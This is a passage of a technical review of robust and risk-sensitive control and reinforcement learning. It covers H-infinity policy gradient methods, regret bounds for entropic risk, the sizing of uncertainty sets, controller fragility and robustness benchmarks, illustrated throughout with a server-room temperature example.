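The natural policy gradient avoids this by dividing the slope by a measure of how much the state varies. As the gain approaches the edge, the temperature under the worst adversary takes longer to die away, so this measure grows at the same rate as the slope and cancels its growth. From a gain of 0.58, the largest step the proof allows moves the gain to 0.83, well inside the range. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove in general that the natural policy gradient and the Gauss-Newton method, which also rescales the step by the curvature of the cost, keep the H-infinity bound at every step and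 reach the best controller. They also studied the plain gradient method but have no such result for it.

They call this behaviour implicit regularisation. The learner stays inside the bound without an explicit check, but only because of the direction of these two methods' steps. In LQR, by contrast, any method that lowers the cost in small enough steps works. The same difficulty affects risk-averse learning, because minimising exponential cost for a linear plant is a special case of their problem.

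### Learning from data instead of a model

The 2019 proof assumes that the learner knows the plant. It guarantees that each new controller stays inside the bound, but the margin can become arbitrarily small. A learner that estimates its gradient from trial runs makes errors, and if the margin is small enough, those errors can push the controller outside the bound.

*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a fixed margin exists for tasks of finite length. The learner estimates the gradient by comparing the costs of runs with slightly altered controllers, rather than calculating it from a model. Sampling the exponential cost or the worst-case ratio directly is difficult, so the learner solves the equivalent game between controller and adversary. The paper also proves that a finite number of runs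 is enough to get close to the best controller, and that some robustness remains throughout. This was the first such result for risk-sensitive or robust linear control.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Cui, Başar and Jiang (2022) study whether small errors accumulate during learning. They treat the learning algorithm as a feedback system and its errors as disturbances. They prove that if the error in each update is small enough, the controller converges to a neighbourhood of the best one, and smaller errors give a smaller neighbourhood. They also prove that the number of adversary updates needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow as training goes on. If it did, the nested method could become too slow to use.

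In the server room example, a learner can tolerate less error as γ gets smaller. With γ = 2, an exact update of the largest allowed size, starting from any gain in the robustly stable range, gives a gain between 0.758 and 0.936. The lower edge of the range is 0.577, so the gain stays in the range even if every update has an error of up to 0.18. With γ = 1.5, the solution is 0.932 and the lower edge is 0.894, so the learner can tolerate an error of only about 0.04. At the strictest possible level, γ = √2, it can tolerate none. A designer who wants more robustness therefore has to estimate each update more accurately, which takes more data.

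Cui and colleagues also give a version that learns from recorded states and actions, without a model or measurements of the noise. They include a way to learn an acceptable starting controller. They tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole.

### Searching for the smallest amplification

A learner can also minimise the H-infinity norm itself, instead of fixing γ and minimising a cost under that bound. This restores the protection that LQR has, because the norm rises to infinity at the edge of stability. But it also introduces a corner at the best gain. In the server room, the amplification falls until k = 1 and then rises, with a slope of −0.71 just before that point and +2.12 just after it. The worst disturbance is steady for gains below 1 and alternates at every step for gains above 1. Because the slope does not shrink towards zero near the best gain, a simple gradient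 method with a fixed step size keeps jumping from one side of it to the other.

Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, give a method that handles such corners using only values of the norm. At each stage it adds a quadratic penalty for moving far from the current controller, which makes the local problem bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. It then approximates that point by comparing the norm at pairs of nearby controllers. The search can't get stuck at a poor controller, because a change of variables makes the whole problem convex. The learner doesn't have to carry out this change, since the proof only requires that it exists.

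The designer can choose the probability with which every controller tried during the search is stable and the final norm is within ε of the best possible. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of entries in the gain matrix and to 1/ε³, ignoring logarithms, so halving ε multiplies the evaluations by about eight. Earlier results for this problem guaranteed only that the search would approach a point where no small change helps, and did not bound the gap between the norm at that point and the best possible norm.

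The theorem gives the number of norm evaluations, not the number of plant runs. Without a model of the plant, each evaluation is an experiment to find the worst disturbance, so learning takes more data than that number suggests. The theorem also assumes a linear plant and a controller that measures the whole state, as do the convergence results of Zhang, Hu and Başar and of Cui and colleagues. None of these results covers LQG, the setting of Doyle's example of a fragile controller.

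### Restraining the adversary in deep reinforcement learning

There is no comparable proof of convergence or stability for neural networks and nonlinear plants. The linear model can also describe a nonlinear plant if the disturbance represents the error in the linear approximation, as Zhang and colleagues note. But the guarantee then covers the real plant only if that error is small enough, and it does not establish that a network will find the controller. Researchers have instead looked for ways to make adversarial training work better in practice.

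In *Taming the Adversary*, the ratio of cost to disturbance energy discourages the adversary from raising the cost simply by pushing harder. Taking the logarithm of the ratio turns it into a difference, so the adversary follows the gradient

(gradient of cost) / cost − (gradient of energy) / energy

A larger disturbance helps the adversary only if it raises the cost by a greater percentage than it raises the disturbance's energy. Two critics estimate the cost and the energy separately, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight such as γ².

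The controller's update still moves in the direction that lowers the cost, and the ratio changes only the step length. Any extra robustness must therefore come from the disturbances used in training.

Unlike the H-infinity norm, the ratio doesn't require the plant to start exactly at its target, which could cause trouble. A plant that starts at its target incurs cost only because of the disturbance. If it starts elsewhere, there is some cost even with no disturbance, so the adversary can raise the ratio without limit by making the disturbance smaller and smaller. In the server room, an adversary that adds heat in proportion to the temperature quadruples the ratio each time it halves the heat it adds. The published algorithm adds 1 to both denominators to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. This also weakens the incentive to shrink the disturbance, but the algorithm no longer optimises the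 ratio exactly.

The paper leaves a formal guarantee to future work. In simulation, its method clearly helped with a double pendulum, where a fall ends the run, but not with an easier single pendulum. This fits the paper's explanation that restraining the adversary matters most when training would otherwise collapse, although two tasks are not much evidence.

### How much data robustness and risk aversion need

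For MDPs with finitely many states, researchers can measure how caution affects the amount of data needed for learning. The effect depends partly on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose an action leads to a loss of 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise no loss. One kind of set limits total variation, for example by allowing up to 0.1 of probability to move from one outcome to another. The worst expected loss is then 10 × (0.01 + 0.1) = 1.10. Another kind limits the chi-square distance, which adds up the squared changes in probability, each divided by the original probability. With a limit of 1, a probability p can rise to p + √(p(1 − p)), and the worst expected loss is almost the same, 1.09.

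If the designer estimates p as 0.005 instead of 0.01, the worst case over the first set falls by 0.05 and the worst case over the second by 0.34. For small errors in the estimate, the second worst case is about six times as sensitive. Because these errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, calculating the second worst case to the same accuracy takes about 35 times as many trials.

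Risk aversion becomes expensive when tasks are long. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that minimise entropic risk without a model or a simulator. They measure regret, the total amount by which the learner's policies fall short of the best one over K runs. If each run has H steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, earlier work had proved that the regret of any algorithm can be at least of the order of

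(exp(θH′) − 1) / (θH) × √K

where H′ grows in proportion to H, and a factor that is polynomial in H is left out. The exponential has a simple source. An outcome with a total cost of H and a probability of exp(−θH) adds 1 to the average of exp(θC), as much as all the cost-free runs together. The learner can't ignore this outcome, but may need about exp(θH) runs to see it once.

For example, with H′ = H and θ = 0.1, the factor in front of √K is 29 for 50 steps and 2,200 for 100 steps. The longer task would need more than 5,000 times as many runs to reach the same average regret per run.

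The best earlier algorithms had a far worse upper bound, with an extra factor of exp(θH²). For 50 steps and θ = 0.1, this factor is a 109-digit number. Fei and colleagues trace it to how the analysis passed errors backwards in time. With the ordinary form of the risk-sensitive Bellman equation, the bound multiplied the error by exp(θH) at each of the H steps. If the learner works with exp(θV) instead, each step multiplies the error only by the exponential of θ times that step's cost, which comes to at most exp(θH) over the whole run. Fei and colleagues also make the bonus for trying unfamiliar actions shrink towards the end of each run, as well as with experience. These changes remove the extra factor, but no algorithm can avoid the exponential in the lower bound.

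In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) prove that, for plants that run forever, a learner can estimate the long-run entropic risk to within ε from about 1/ε² steps of a single run. Each backward step multiplies the exponential value function by exp(θ × cost), so over an endless run the values would grow or shrink without limit. The algorithm therefore rescales them after every update, and the scaling factor gives the risk per step. By the duality between entropic risk and relative entropy, the same guarantee holds for a robust MDP in which nature is penalized for changing the probabilities.

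This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound, because the 1/ε² omits constants that depend on the problem. One of them can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the influence of the starting point on the exact calculation begins to shrink. The theorem also requires that, under every fixed policy, the plant can get from any state to any other and doesn't fall into a fixed cycle. A robot that can be permanently damaged doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem excludes some of the cases in which a designer would most want a risk-averse policy.

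### Learning to be safe on new tasks

All of these results concern one task at a time. An agent deployed for many tasks has to behave safely on some it has never seen. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) uses LQR and H-infinity control to argue that behaving safely on new tasks is harder to learn than merely performing them well. In its theory, a task is a choice of state weights in the quadratic cost. The agent learns by imitating a teacher on some of the tasks, either an "unsafe" teacher that uses LQR or a "safe" one that uses the H-infinity controller with the smallest possible γ.

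Take, for example, a room that loses most of its heat without control. Let x(t+1) = 0.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with a cost of q x² + u² per step, where the operator can set q anywhere from 0 to 1. As q rises from 0 to 1, the LQR gain rises gradually from 0 to 0.10. The H-infinity gain rises from 0 to 0.20 by q = 0.16 and then stays there. Suppose an agent copies each teacher perfectly at q = 0 and q = 1, the only tasks it has seen, and interpolates linearly between them. At q = 0.16, its gain would be off by 0.012 with the LQR teacher and by 0.168, about 14 times as much, with the H-infinity teacher.

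The steepness of such a curve is its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. Slutzky and colleagues prove a lower bound on the ratio of the safe curve's steepness to the other curve's. When the plant's parts are aligned most favourably and control and its cost are both scaled to 1, the bound is 1/(6a), where a is the largest factor by which the plant can multiply its state in one step without control. The bound grows without limit as a approaches 0.

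The theorem's conditions are restrictive. With the same scaling, a must be below 0.26, which means that the plant loses more than 74% of any deviation at each step without control. The original server room, where a = 1, is far outside this range. The bound also exceeds 1 only if a is below 1/6. For the room with a = 0.2, it gives 0.83, although the true ratio is 6. The theorem also assumes that the plant's matrices are symmetric and commute, so the plant splits into separate one-dimensional problems. In random plants with four state variables, the estimated ratio was consistently above 1 even when these conditions failed, so the effect seems to be more general than the proof.

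They then tested whether the pattern appears outside linear control. A neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to different positions. Its safe teacher either avoided forbidden regions or withstood an adversarial force. A small language model with about a billion parameters learned to carry out customer-records tasks in a simulated web browser by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe version of this teacher had instructions to avoid risky actions and warn the user about problems such as invalid email addresses. The numbers below measure how far the agent's actions were from its teacher's.

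| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear plant, limited data | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands force | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language model | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

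On new tasks, the safe teacher was harder to imitate in every setting, by a factor of about 120 for the linear plant, 6 to 8 for the quadcopter and 1.5 for the language model. The language model result may have another explanation. The safe teacher's input included its safety rules, but the small model's included only the task, the web pages and the earlier commands, so it had to infer the rules from examples. That would make new tasks harder even if the safe action did not change especially steeply with the task.

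The error also measures distance from the teacher, so it doesn't show how often the agents acted dangerously. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation, and that other kinds of training might behave differently. Still, the linear case shows that an agent can be perfectly safe on the training tasks and make large errors on new ones. The researchers suggest looking for a way to describe tasks to the agent so that similar descriptions call for similar safe behaviour. In the room with a = 0.2, for example, the H-infinity gain would be such a description, but an operator would need to solve the control problem to write it down.

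## How large the uncertainty set should be, and what it costs

A designer has to choose the uncertainty set before calculating or training a minimax controller. Critics of minimax design usually complain that the set is too large, but it can also leave out errors that occur in practice. A single set can have both faults, for example if it allows for needlessly large errors in a coefficient but for no delay.

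### The price in normal conditions

In the server room, the price of protection is the extra average cost when the nominal model is right.

| γ requested | Gain k | Guaranteed tolerance 1/γ | Average cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (LQR) | 0.618 | 0 | 1.618 | none |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.618 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.25 | 1.621 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.758 | 0.50 | 1.673 | 3.4% |
| √2 | 1 | 0.71 | 2.000 | 23.6% |

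As the guaranteed tolerance increases, the cost rises slowly at first and then steeply. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.50 adds 3.4% to the cost, and raising it from 0.50 to 0.71 adds another 20%.

Suppose some rooms are bad, with d = 0.5, and the rest are normal and match the model. Compared with LQR, the gain 0.758 raises the cost per step by 0.055 in a normal room and lowers it by 2.72 in a bad one, so it reduces the average cost if more than 2% of rooms are bad. Raising the gain from 0.758 to 1 reduces the average further only if more than 28% are bad. The criticism that robust designs are too cautious is therefore fair for the strictest design for this room, but weak for a moderate one.

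Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for a general rule in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*. They consider a plant disturbed by both random noise and an adversary, whose disturbance has a mean square of at most ε. They prove that the best controller is an H-infinity controller at a level γ that depends on both ε and the noise. In the server room with noise of variance 1, an adversary with ε = 0.76 leads to γ = 2. If the noise variance doubles and ε stays the same, γ rises to 2.2 and the designer becomes less cautious, whereas a designer who minimises entropic risk with a fixed θ would become more cautious.

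Lee and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the extra cost. For a given plant, both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴ as γ grows. In the room example, the extra cost falls by a factor of 17 between γ = 4 and γ = 8, close to the factor of 16 that this rate implies.

The bounds also indicate which plants have the highest price. The upper bound grows when the control has little influence over some part of the state. The lower bound grows when disturbances can easily move the plant under its LQR controller. A server room with half-strength cooling has both problems. At γ = 4 its price is 2.0%, compared with 0.16% for the original room. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a plant with two state variables, where the control acts on one variable and reaches the other only through a coupling. As they weakened the coupling, the gap between the LQR controller and the robust one widened.

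These bounds are more useful for comparing plants than for estimating the extra cost of a particular design. At γ = 2, the lower bound for the server room is 0.018, about a third of the true extra cost. The upper bound contains an unspecified constant and applies to this room only when γ is above about 2.5.

Lee and colleagues also simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitching motion. With ordinary zero-mean noise, the LQR controller performed best and their mixed design came close. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly, the mixed design did better than LQR, pure H-infinity control and an older compromise between the two. It also did best against the worst-case adversary, but that is weaker evidence than the drifting-noise result because the design was built for that adversary.

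### What a reduction in sensitivity costs elsewhere

Average cost hides another price, which appears in S, the sensitivity that Zames minimised. Hendrik Bode proved in 1945 that, for a stable plant and controller,

integral of ln |S| over all frequencies = 0

provided that the loop is stable and its response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, at least in proportion to 1/frequency². Where feedback reduces a disturbance, ln |S| is negative, so there must be other frequencies at which feedback makes the disturbance worse.

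An ideal LQR loop avoids this amplification because Kalman's inequality, |1 + L| ≥ 1, means that |S| never exceeds 1. Bode's condition doesn't hold for such a loop, since its gain falls off too slowly at high frequencies. Real actuators and sensors add lag, which makes the gain fall off faster and brings the amplification back.

The server room works in discrete steps, and a version of the same law still holds for every stabilising gain. The columns below show the temperature swings with and without control.

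| Gain k | Swing when the disturbance repeats every 24 steps | Swing when it alternates at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 41% of the uncontrolled swing | 145% |
| 0.758 | 34% | 161% |
| 1 | 26% | 200% |

A higher gain suppresses slow disturbances better but amplifies fast ones more. The engineer can choose the frequencies at which this amplification occurs but can't remove it. This helps explain why the strictest design was the least tolerant of late cooling, since a delay matters most for fast signals.

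In the lecture slides *Robust Control*, Seiler (2019) credits the practical lesson to Gunter Stein's 1989 Bode lecture, *Respect the Unstable*. Extending good performance to faster signals raises the peak in |S|, which reduces robustness. Seiler gives |S| ≤ 2 at all frequencies as a typical design limit, and the gain of 1 produces a peak of exactly 2.

The location of the peak matters because models are usually least accurate at high frequencies. Seiler shows measurements from several voice-coil motors, which differ from one another and depart from the simplified model as the frequency rises. A designer who demands too much performance at low frequencies can therefore push the amplification into the range where the model is least reliable.

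Each unstable mode of a plant adds π times its growth rate to the right-hand side of Bode's equation, so amplification has to outweigh suppression. For the server room with d = 0.5, the average of ln |S| is ln 1.5 under any stabilising gain, so the peak of |S| is always at least 1.5.

### Choosing the size

The most direct way to size the set is to use a confidence region from data. Suppose the engineer knows the strength of the cooling and estimates d from N steps of ordinary operation with the LQR gain. With 100 steps, the 95% range is about ±0.18. The minimax gain for this range is 0.775, and it performs 4.2% worse than the optimal gain if the estimate happens to be exactly right. This loss falls to 1.1% with 400 steps and 0.3% with 1,600. Four times as much data halves the width of the range and cuts the loss to about a quarter.

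A confidence region covers only errors in the model's parameters. If the real room has a delay that the model omits, more data will shrink the range around the best-fitting value of d, although no value of d describes the room. The designer then becomes less cautious even though the model is still wrong.

Hansen and Sargent use detection-error probabilities instead. Their method asks how easily the available data could distinguish the nominal model from the worst-case one:

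1. Choose a level of caution and calculate the worst-case model that goes with it.
2. Simulate data from the nominal model, as long as the real record, and count how often the worst-case model fits them better.
3. Simulate data from the worst-case model and count how often the nominal model fits better.
4. Average the two error rates. A rate near 50% means that the data can't separate the models, and a rate near zero means that the data would already have ruled out the worst case.

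The designer then raises the level of caution until the error rate falls to a chosen value. At γ = 2, the opponent in the server room behaves like a parameter error of d = 0.19. With 100 steps of data, a test between d = 0 and d = 0.19 is wrong about 16% of the time, so the worst case is still plausible. With 400 steps, the error rate is about 2%. To keep it at 16%, the designer would reduce caution by raising γ to 2.7, and the performance loss from caution would fall from 3.4% to 0.9%. This calculation leaves out the tilted distribution's higher noise variance, which the data would reveal sooner.

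The two methods lead to similar losses in nominal performance here, as expected, since both rest on the same statistics. The advantage of the detection-error method is that an error rate is easier to judge than a value of γ or θ, though the designer still has to choose the rate.

In adversarial training, the size of the set is usually one fixed limit on the adversary's strength. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that no single limit suits every state. An agent on open ground can recover from an attack that hides nearly everything it observes, but the same attack makes it impossible to cross a narrow bridge, and the agent learns nothing from failing every time. Rectangular sets make this worse because they let the adversary attack at full strength in every state.

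Their method limits the damage an attack can do rather than its force. For each state and action, it compares the lowest achievable cost without an attack to the lowest under the worst attack. It allows an attack only if a policy adapted to that attack could still recover a fraction α of the difference. (This α is unrelated to the one in CVaR.) With α = 1 the adversary can do no lasting harm, and with α = 0 it has its full strength.

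In effect, the controller scores each option by roughly α times its normal cost plus 1 − α times its worst cost. For example, a direct route might cost 10 normally and 100 at worst, while a detour costs 20 and 40. With α = 0.6, the direct route scores 46 and the detour 28, so the controller takes the detour. With α = 0.9, the scores are 19 and 22, so it takes the direct route. In a small grid world with a large uncertainty set, ordinary minimax planning produced a policy so cautious that it avoided the goal, while the modified version with α = 0.3 reached it.

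For neural networks, a critic estimates how much an attack of each size will hurt future performance. The algorithm tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that satisfies the α constraint, then draws the actual size at random so that training also includes weaker and stronger attacks. Schott and colleagues tested this on the Half-Cheetah, with attacks on its observations. Policies trained at one attack size coped mainly with that size and did much worse against stronger or even weaker attacks. Varying the size at random helped, and training with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without attacks.

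This is useful evidence against a fixed limit, though it comes from one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting and no attacks on the dynamics. The designer still has to choose the outer limit, which Schott and colleagues found by trial. A larger outer limit doesn't always produce more caution. If the worst attack makes every route equally bad, it no longer affects which route the controller chooses, and the controller returns to the one that is best without attacks.

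Sometimes the designer has a forecast of the disturbance, for example because it comes from other controllers with goals of their own. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, let an imaginary adversary choose the other controllers' actions. It pays a charge s for the energy of its action v and a charge m for departing from the forecast f. The two charges combine into one:

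s v² + m (v − f)² = (s + m) (v − m f / (s + m))² + a constant

The adversary's penalty is therefore smallest when its action is a fraction m/(s + m) of the forecast. As m grows, the adversary has to follow the forecast more closely, so the controller can rely on the forecast more. When m falls to zero, the forecast has no effect and the problem becomes an H-infinity problem.

When two controllers share a job, trusting a forecast can leave too little margin. In one example, a plant multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, and each controller relies on the other for part of the control. Together they shrink the state by only about 2% per step. If one of them hedges with m = 1.2, the state shrinks by more than half per step.

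A larger simulation shows how much robustness reduces performance. In it, a central node and four outer nodes steer a network toward a target, and only the central node's policy changes.

| Centre's policy | Cost if the others act as forecast | Cost if two of them are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the forecast | 2.45 | 19.70 |
| Hedges, m = 0.05 | 4.51 | 9.18 |

Hedging raises the cost by 84% in normal conditions and cuts it by more than half under attack. It lowers the expected cost if the chance of an attack is above 16%. The true threshold is probably higher, because the hostile nodes used exactly the strategy that the centre had prepared for.

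Velasevic and colleagues also found cases in which caution improved results even without an attack. When every controller hedged a little, each did more of the shared work and the total cost fell. In a simulated market, firms earned more because caution led them to produce less, which is worse for their customers. A single controller acting on a passive plant cannot benefit this way, so departing from the nominal optimum always reduces its nominal performance.

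### Failures outside the set

Making the set larger doesn't help if it still leaves out the errors the controller is sensitive to. Seiler points out that, with unlimited data, reinforcement learning on Doyle's LQG example converges to the same fragile controller that Doyle calculated. Adding process noise during training makes the margin even smaller, just as raising σ did in Doyle's calculation. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied each control action by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b during training, which restored robustness in a simulated flexible structure. Here b sets the size of an uncertainty set that includes the relevant error, a change in the strength of the control action.

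The uncertainty set may not cover errors in the controller itself. Robust design usually assumes that the engineer will build the controller exactly as calculated, although components have tolerances and computers round numbers. *Robust, fragile, or optimal?* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) presents examples, including LQG-type, H-infinity and μ designs, in which tiny changes to the controller's coefficients made the loop unstable. According to the paper, such fragility usually comes with very poor gain and phase margins, so an engineer who checks those margins may notice it.

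The reply appeared the next year in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Makila objected that engineers already knew about the problem and that the examples were badly chosen. He added that a designer could fix the problem by changing the optimisation criterion or the way the controller is implemented. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on all four points.

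Part of the dispute was about how to measure fragility. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio recalculated the examples, including a μ controller for a magnetic suspension whose 14 coefficients range from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷. Keel and Bhattacharyya had taken the smallest vector of coefficient changes that destabilises the loop and divided its length by the length of the vector of all the coefficients. The result suggested that the loop could tolerate a change of only about 10⁻¹³ percent in each coefficient. But the destabilising change cuts the smallest coefficient by 80% and leaves the others almost untouched. The ratio is tiny only because the calculation divides by the much larger coefficients.

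Moreira and Basilio instead asked by what percentage all the coefficients could change at once, with each free to rise or fall. For the suspension, the answer was 6.58%, so an engineer could round its coefficients to two significant figures and still have a stable loop.

The correction doesn't remove the fragility in every example. For the best-known one, an H-infinity controller that maximises how far the plant's gain can rise, the tolerance increased about 1,800 times, from 0.00002% to 0.0377%. But rounding a coefficient to four significant figures can change it by up to 0.05%, which exceeds that tolerance, so Keel and Bhattacharyya were right that this controller is fragile. Moreira and Basilio attribute the fragility to the choice of criterion and weights, not to H-infinity optimisation itself.

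Their diagnosis is convincing, because the plant is close to uncontrollable. It has an unstable mode with a growth rate of 2 and a right-half-plane zero at 1. Together these make the peak of |S| at least (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 under every stabilising controller, well above the usual limit of 2. They also limit the gain margin to a factor of 4, and the design had pushed it to 3.5 without penalising the effect on the other margins. An engineer could have calculated both limits before designing any controller, and might have concluded that the plant needed another sensor or actuator.

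## What benchmarks, robots and aircraft show

Most of the evidence about robust policies comes from simulators, where researchers can test two policies under exactly the same faults but have to choose those faults themselves. An aircraft in service meets unplanned faults, but it usually flies with one controller, so there is no way to see how another would have handled them. Reinforcement learning benchmarks report a score, which is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

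### Early simulations

Morimoto and Doya trained two controllers to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The robust controller learned the H-infinity game, and the other used standard reinforcement learning. The training pendulum was one metre long, weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both controllers succeeded on this pendulum, and the standard one needed fewer swings. Morimoto and Doya then raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but the standard one failed.

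The pendulum's equation of motion shows what kind of error this was. For a length of one metre,

acceleration = 9.8 sin(angle) + torque / m − (μ / m) × speed

where m is the weight in kilograms and μ the friction coefficient. Tripling m leaves the effect of gravity unchanged and cuts the effect of the motor to a third. The last coefficient rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The test was therefore largely one of a weak actuator, and a severe one, since even the LQR guarantee for linear plants stops at half strength. But it was a single changed setting, so it doesn't show how far the robust controller's tolerance extends or where the standard one begins to fail. In their 2005 article, Morimoto and Doya added a second task, in which a cart swings up a pole.

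Pinto and colleagues ran a larger experiment comparing adversarial training with the same learning algorithm without an adversary. They trained 50 policies for each simulated robot, from different random starts, all with the standard masses and friction. In the tests they varied the torso mass of the Half-Cheetah, the hopper and the walker, then the friction, and, for the Half-Cheetah and the hopper, both at once. Their plots show higher scores for the adversarially trained policies at most combinations.

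Training with an adversary also helped on some tasks when the test model was the same as the training model. The best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444 on the Half-Cheetah, against 5,093 for the best ordinary one, and 5,854 against 5,418 on the walker. On the hopper and the swimmer it scored about 1% lower. No robust policy can outscore the optimal policy for the nominal plant on that plant, so ordinary training had probably stopped short of the optimum on the Half-Cheetah and the walker. An adversary can apparently help a learner find a better policy even when there is no model error to protect against.

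The gains under changed mass and friction are hard to interpret because Pinto and colleagues had no domain-randomised policy for comparison. The improvement might have come from any variation in training, not specifically from a learned opponent. The baseline and adversarially trained policies had the same number of training iterations, but each adversarial iteration also included runs for updating the adversary. In another test, a new adversary learned to attack each finished policy. The adversarially trained policies did better, but as Pinto and colleagues point out, they had trained on similar adversaries.

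Seiler and Venkataraman tested for fragility on the flexible structure from the previous section. The structure had four state variables, but they limited the learner to controllers with three, which ruled out the LQG controller. Learning still converged to a policy with small stability margins. A learned policy can therefore have the fragility that Doyle found in LQG even when its form is different.

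### How the choice of test can decide the winner

The server room example shows how much a benchmark's result can depend on the perturbations used. The table adds a narrower range of d and a delay to the earlier comparison of three gains. Entries are average costs per step, so lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary, k = 0.618 | Domain randomisation, k = 0.755 | Minimax, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over d within ±0.2 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 2.03 |
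| Worst d within ±0.2 | 2.09 | 1.96 | 2.08 |
| Average over d within ±0.5 | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Worst d within ±0.5 | 6.22 | 3.53 | 2.67 |
| Cooling one step late | 3.62 | 5.41 | grows without limit |

Each controller performs best on at least one test. Testing only d within ±0.5 would favour domain randomisation on average and minimax in the worst case, while testing only a delay would favour the ordinary controller. All of these results are correct, but an engineer can use them only if the tested errors resemble those of the real plant.

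### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, compared five training methods on five simulated robots. They built every method on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and used the same network sizes, five million training steps and ten random starts for each. The five methods were:

- plain TD3, trained only on the nominal robot;
- domain randomisation over the test range;
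- RARL, the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues;
- NR-MDP, one of Tessler's methods, in which an adversary alters the actions;
- M2TD3, published in 2022, in which an adversary learns to set the robot's physical parameters to their most harmful values.

For each robot, the test used a grid of values for three parameters, either masses alone or masses and friction, and every policy ran at each grid point. A policy's worst-case score is its lowest on the grid, and its average score is its mean over the grid. To combine results across robots, Zouitine and colleagues rescaled the scores so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

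| Training method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The ranking matches the server room with d within ±0.5. The method that trained for the worst case won the worst case, and the one that trained for the average won the average. The two older adversarial methods were disappointing, since domain randomisation beat both of them on both measures. RARL did beat domain randomisation in the worst case on two robots, the four-legged Ant and a humanoid that has to stand up. (The text of the paper gives the opposite pattern, but its tables are clear.)

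The original scores show how firm these conclusions are.

| Robot | Worst case, M2TD3 | Worst case, domain randomisation | Average, M2TD3 | Average, domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,323 | 20 | 5,577 | 7,501 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,032 | 2,211 | 4,001 | 6,170 |
| Hopper | 274 | 245 | 1,193 | 1,688 |
| Humanoid | 71,901 | 64,887 | 109,598 | 110,939 |
| Walker | 2,214 | 1,318 | 4,311 | 4,611 |

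Results varied widely between random starts, and the evidence that domain randomisation does better on average is stronger than the evidence that M2TD3 does better in the worst case. Based on the published standard deviations, domain randomisation's lead in average performance is more than twice its standard error for the Ant, the Half-Cheetah and the hopper. M2TD3's lead in worst-case performance is more than twice its standard error only for the Ant, although the walker comes close.

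Having the best worst-case score also doesn't mean that a policy is safe. On the four robots other than the humanoid, M2TD3's worst score was between 23% and 51% of its own average. On the hopper, its rescaled worst-case score of 1 corresponds to 274 points, compared with an average of 1,193.

NR-MDP, which trains a policy to withstand altered actions, shows how narrow robustness can be. On Half-Cheetah it scored about 11,000 against the adversary it had trained with. When the test changed the masses and friction instead, its average fell to 1,389, below plain TD3's 2,351.

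The comparison was more careful than most, but it still favoured some methods. M2TD3 and domain randomisation trained on the same ranges that the test covered, whereas NR-MDP trained on a different kind of error. Zouitine and colleagues list the settings for plain TD3 and M2TD3 but don't report tuning every method equally. The methods trained for the same number of steps but didn't use the same amount of computation, because M2TD3 also has to update an adversary. On the walker, RARL stabilised only towards the end of training, so longer training might have changed its ranking.

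The ranges were also very wide. The Half-Cheetah's nominal friction is 0.4, and the test ran from 0.1 to 4.0, so about 82% of the range had more than twice the nominal friction. Most of the test was therefore far from the conditions plain TD3 was trained on. Because the averages cover the whole range, they don't show how much a robust policy loses when the nominal model is right. The previous section calculated that loss for the server room.

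On the Half-Cheetah, domain randomisation matched M2TD3 even in the worst case. Zouitine and colleagues give the plausible explanation that the robot is naturally well balanced, so changes in mass or friction seldom destabilise it and a cautious policy gains little. Results for the two pendulums in *Taming the Adversary* suggested much the same.

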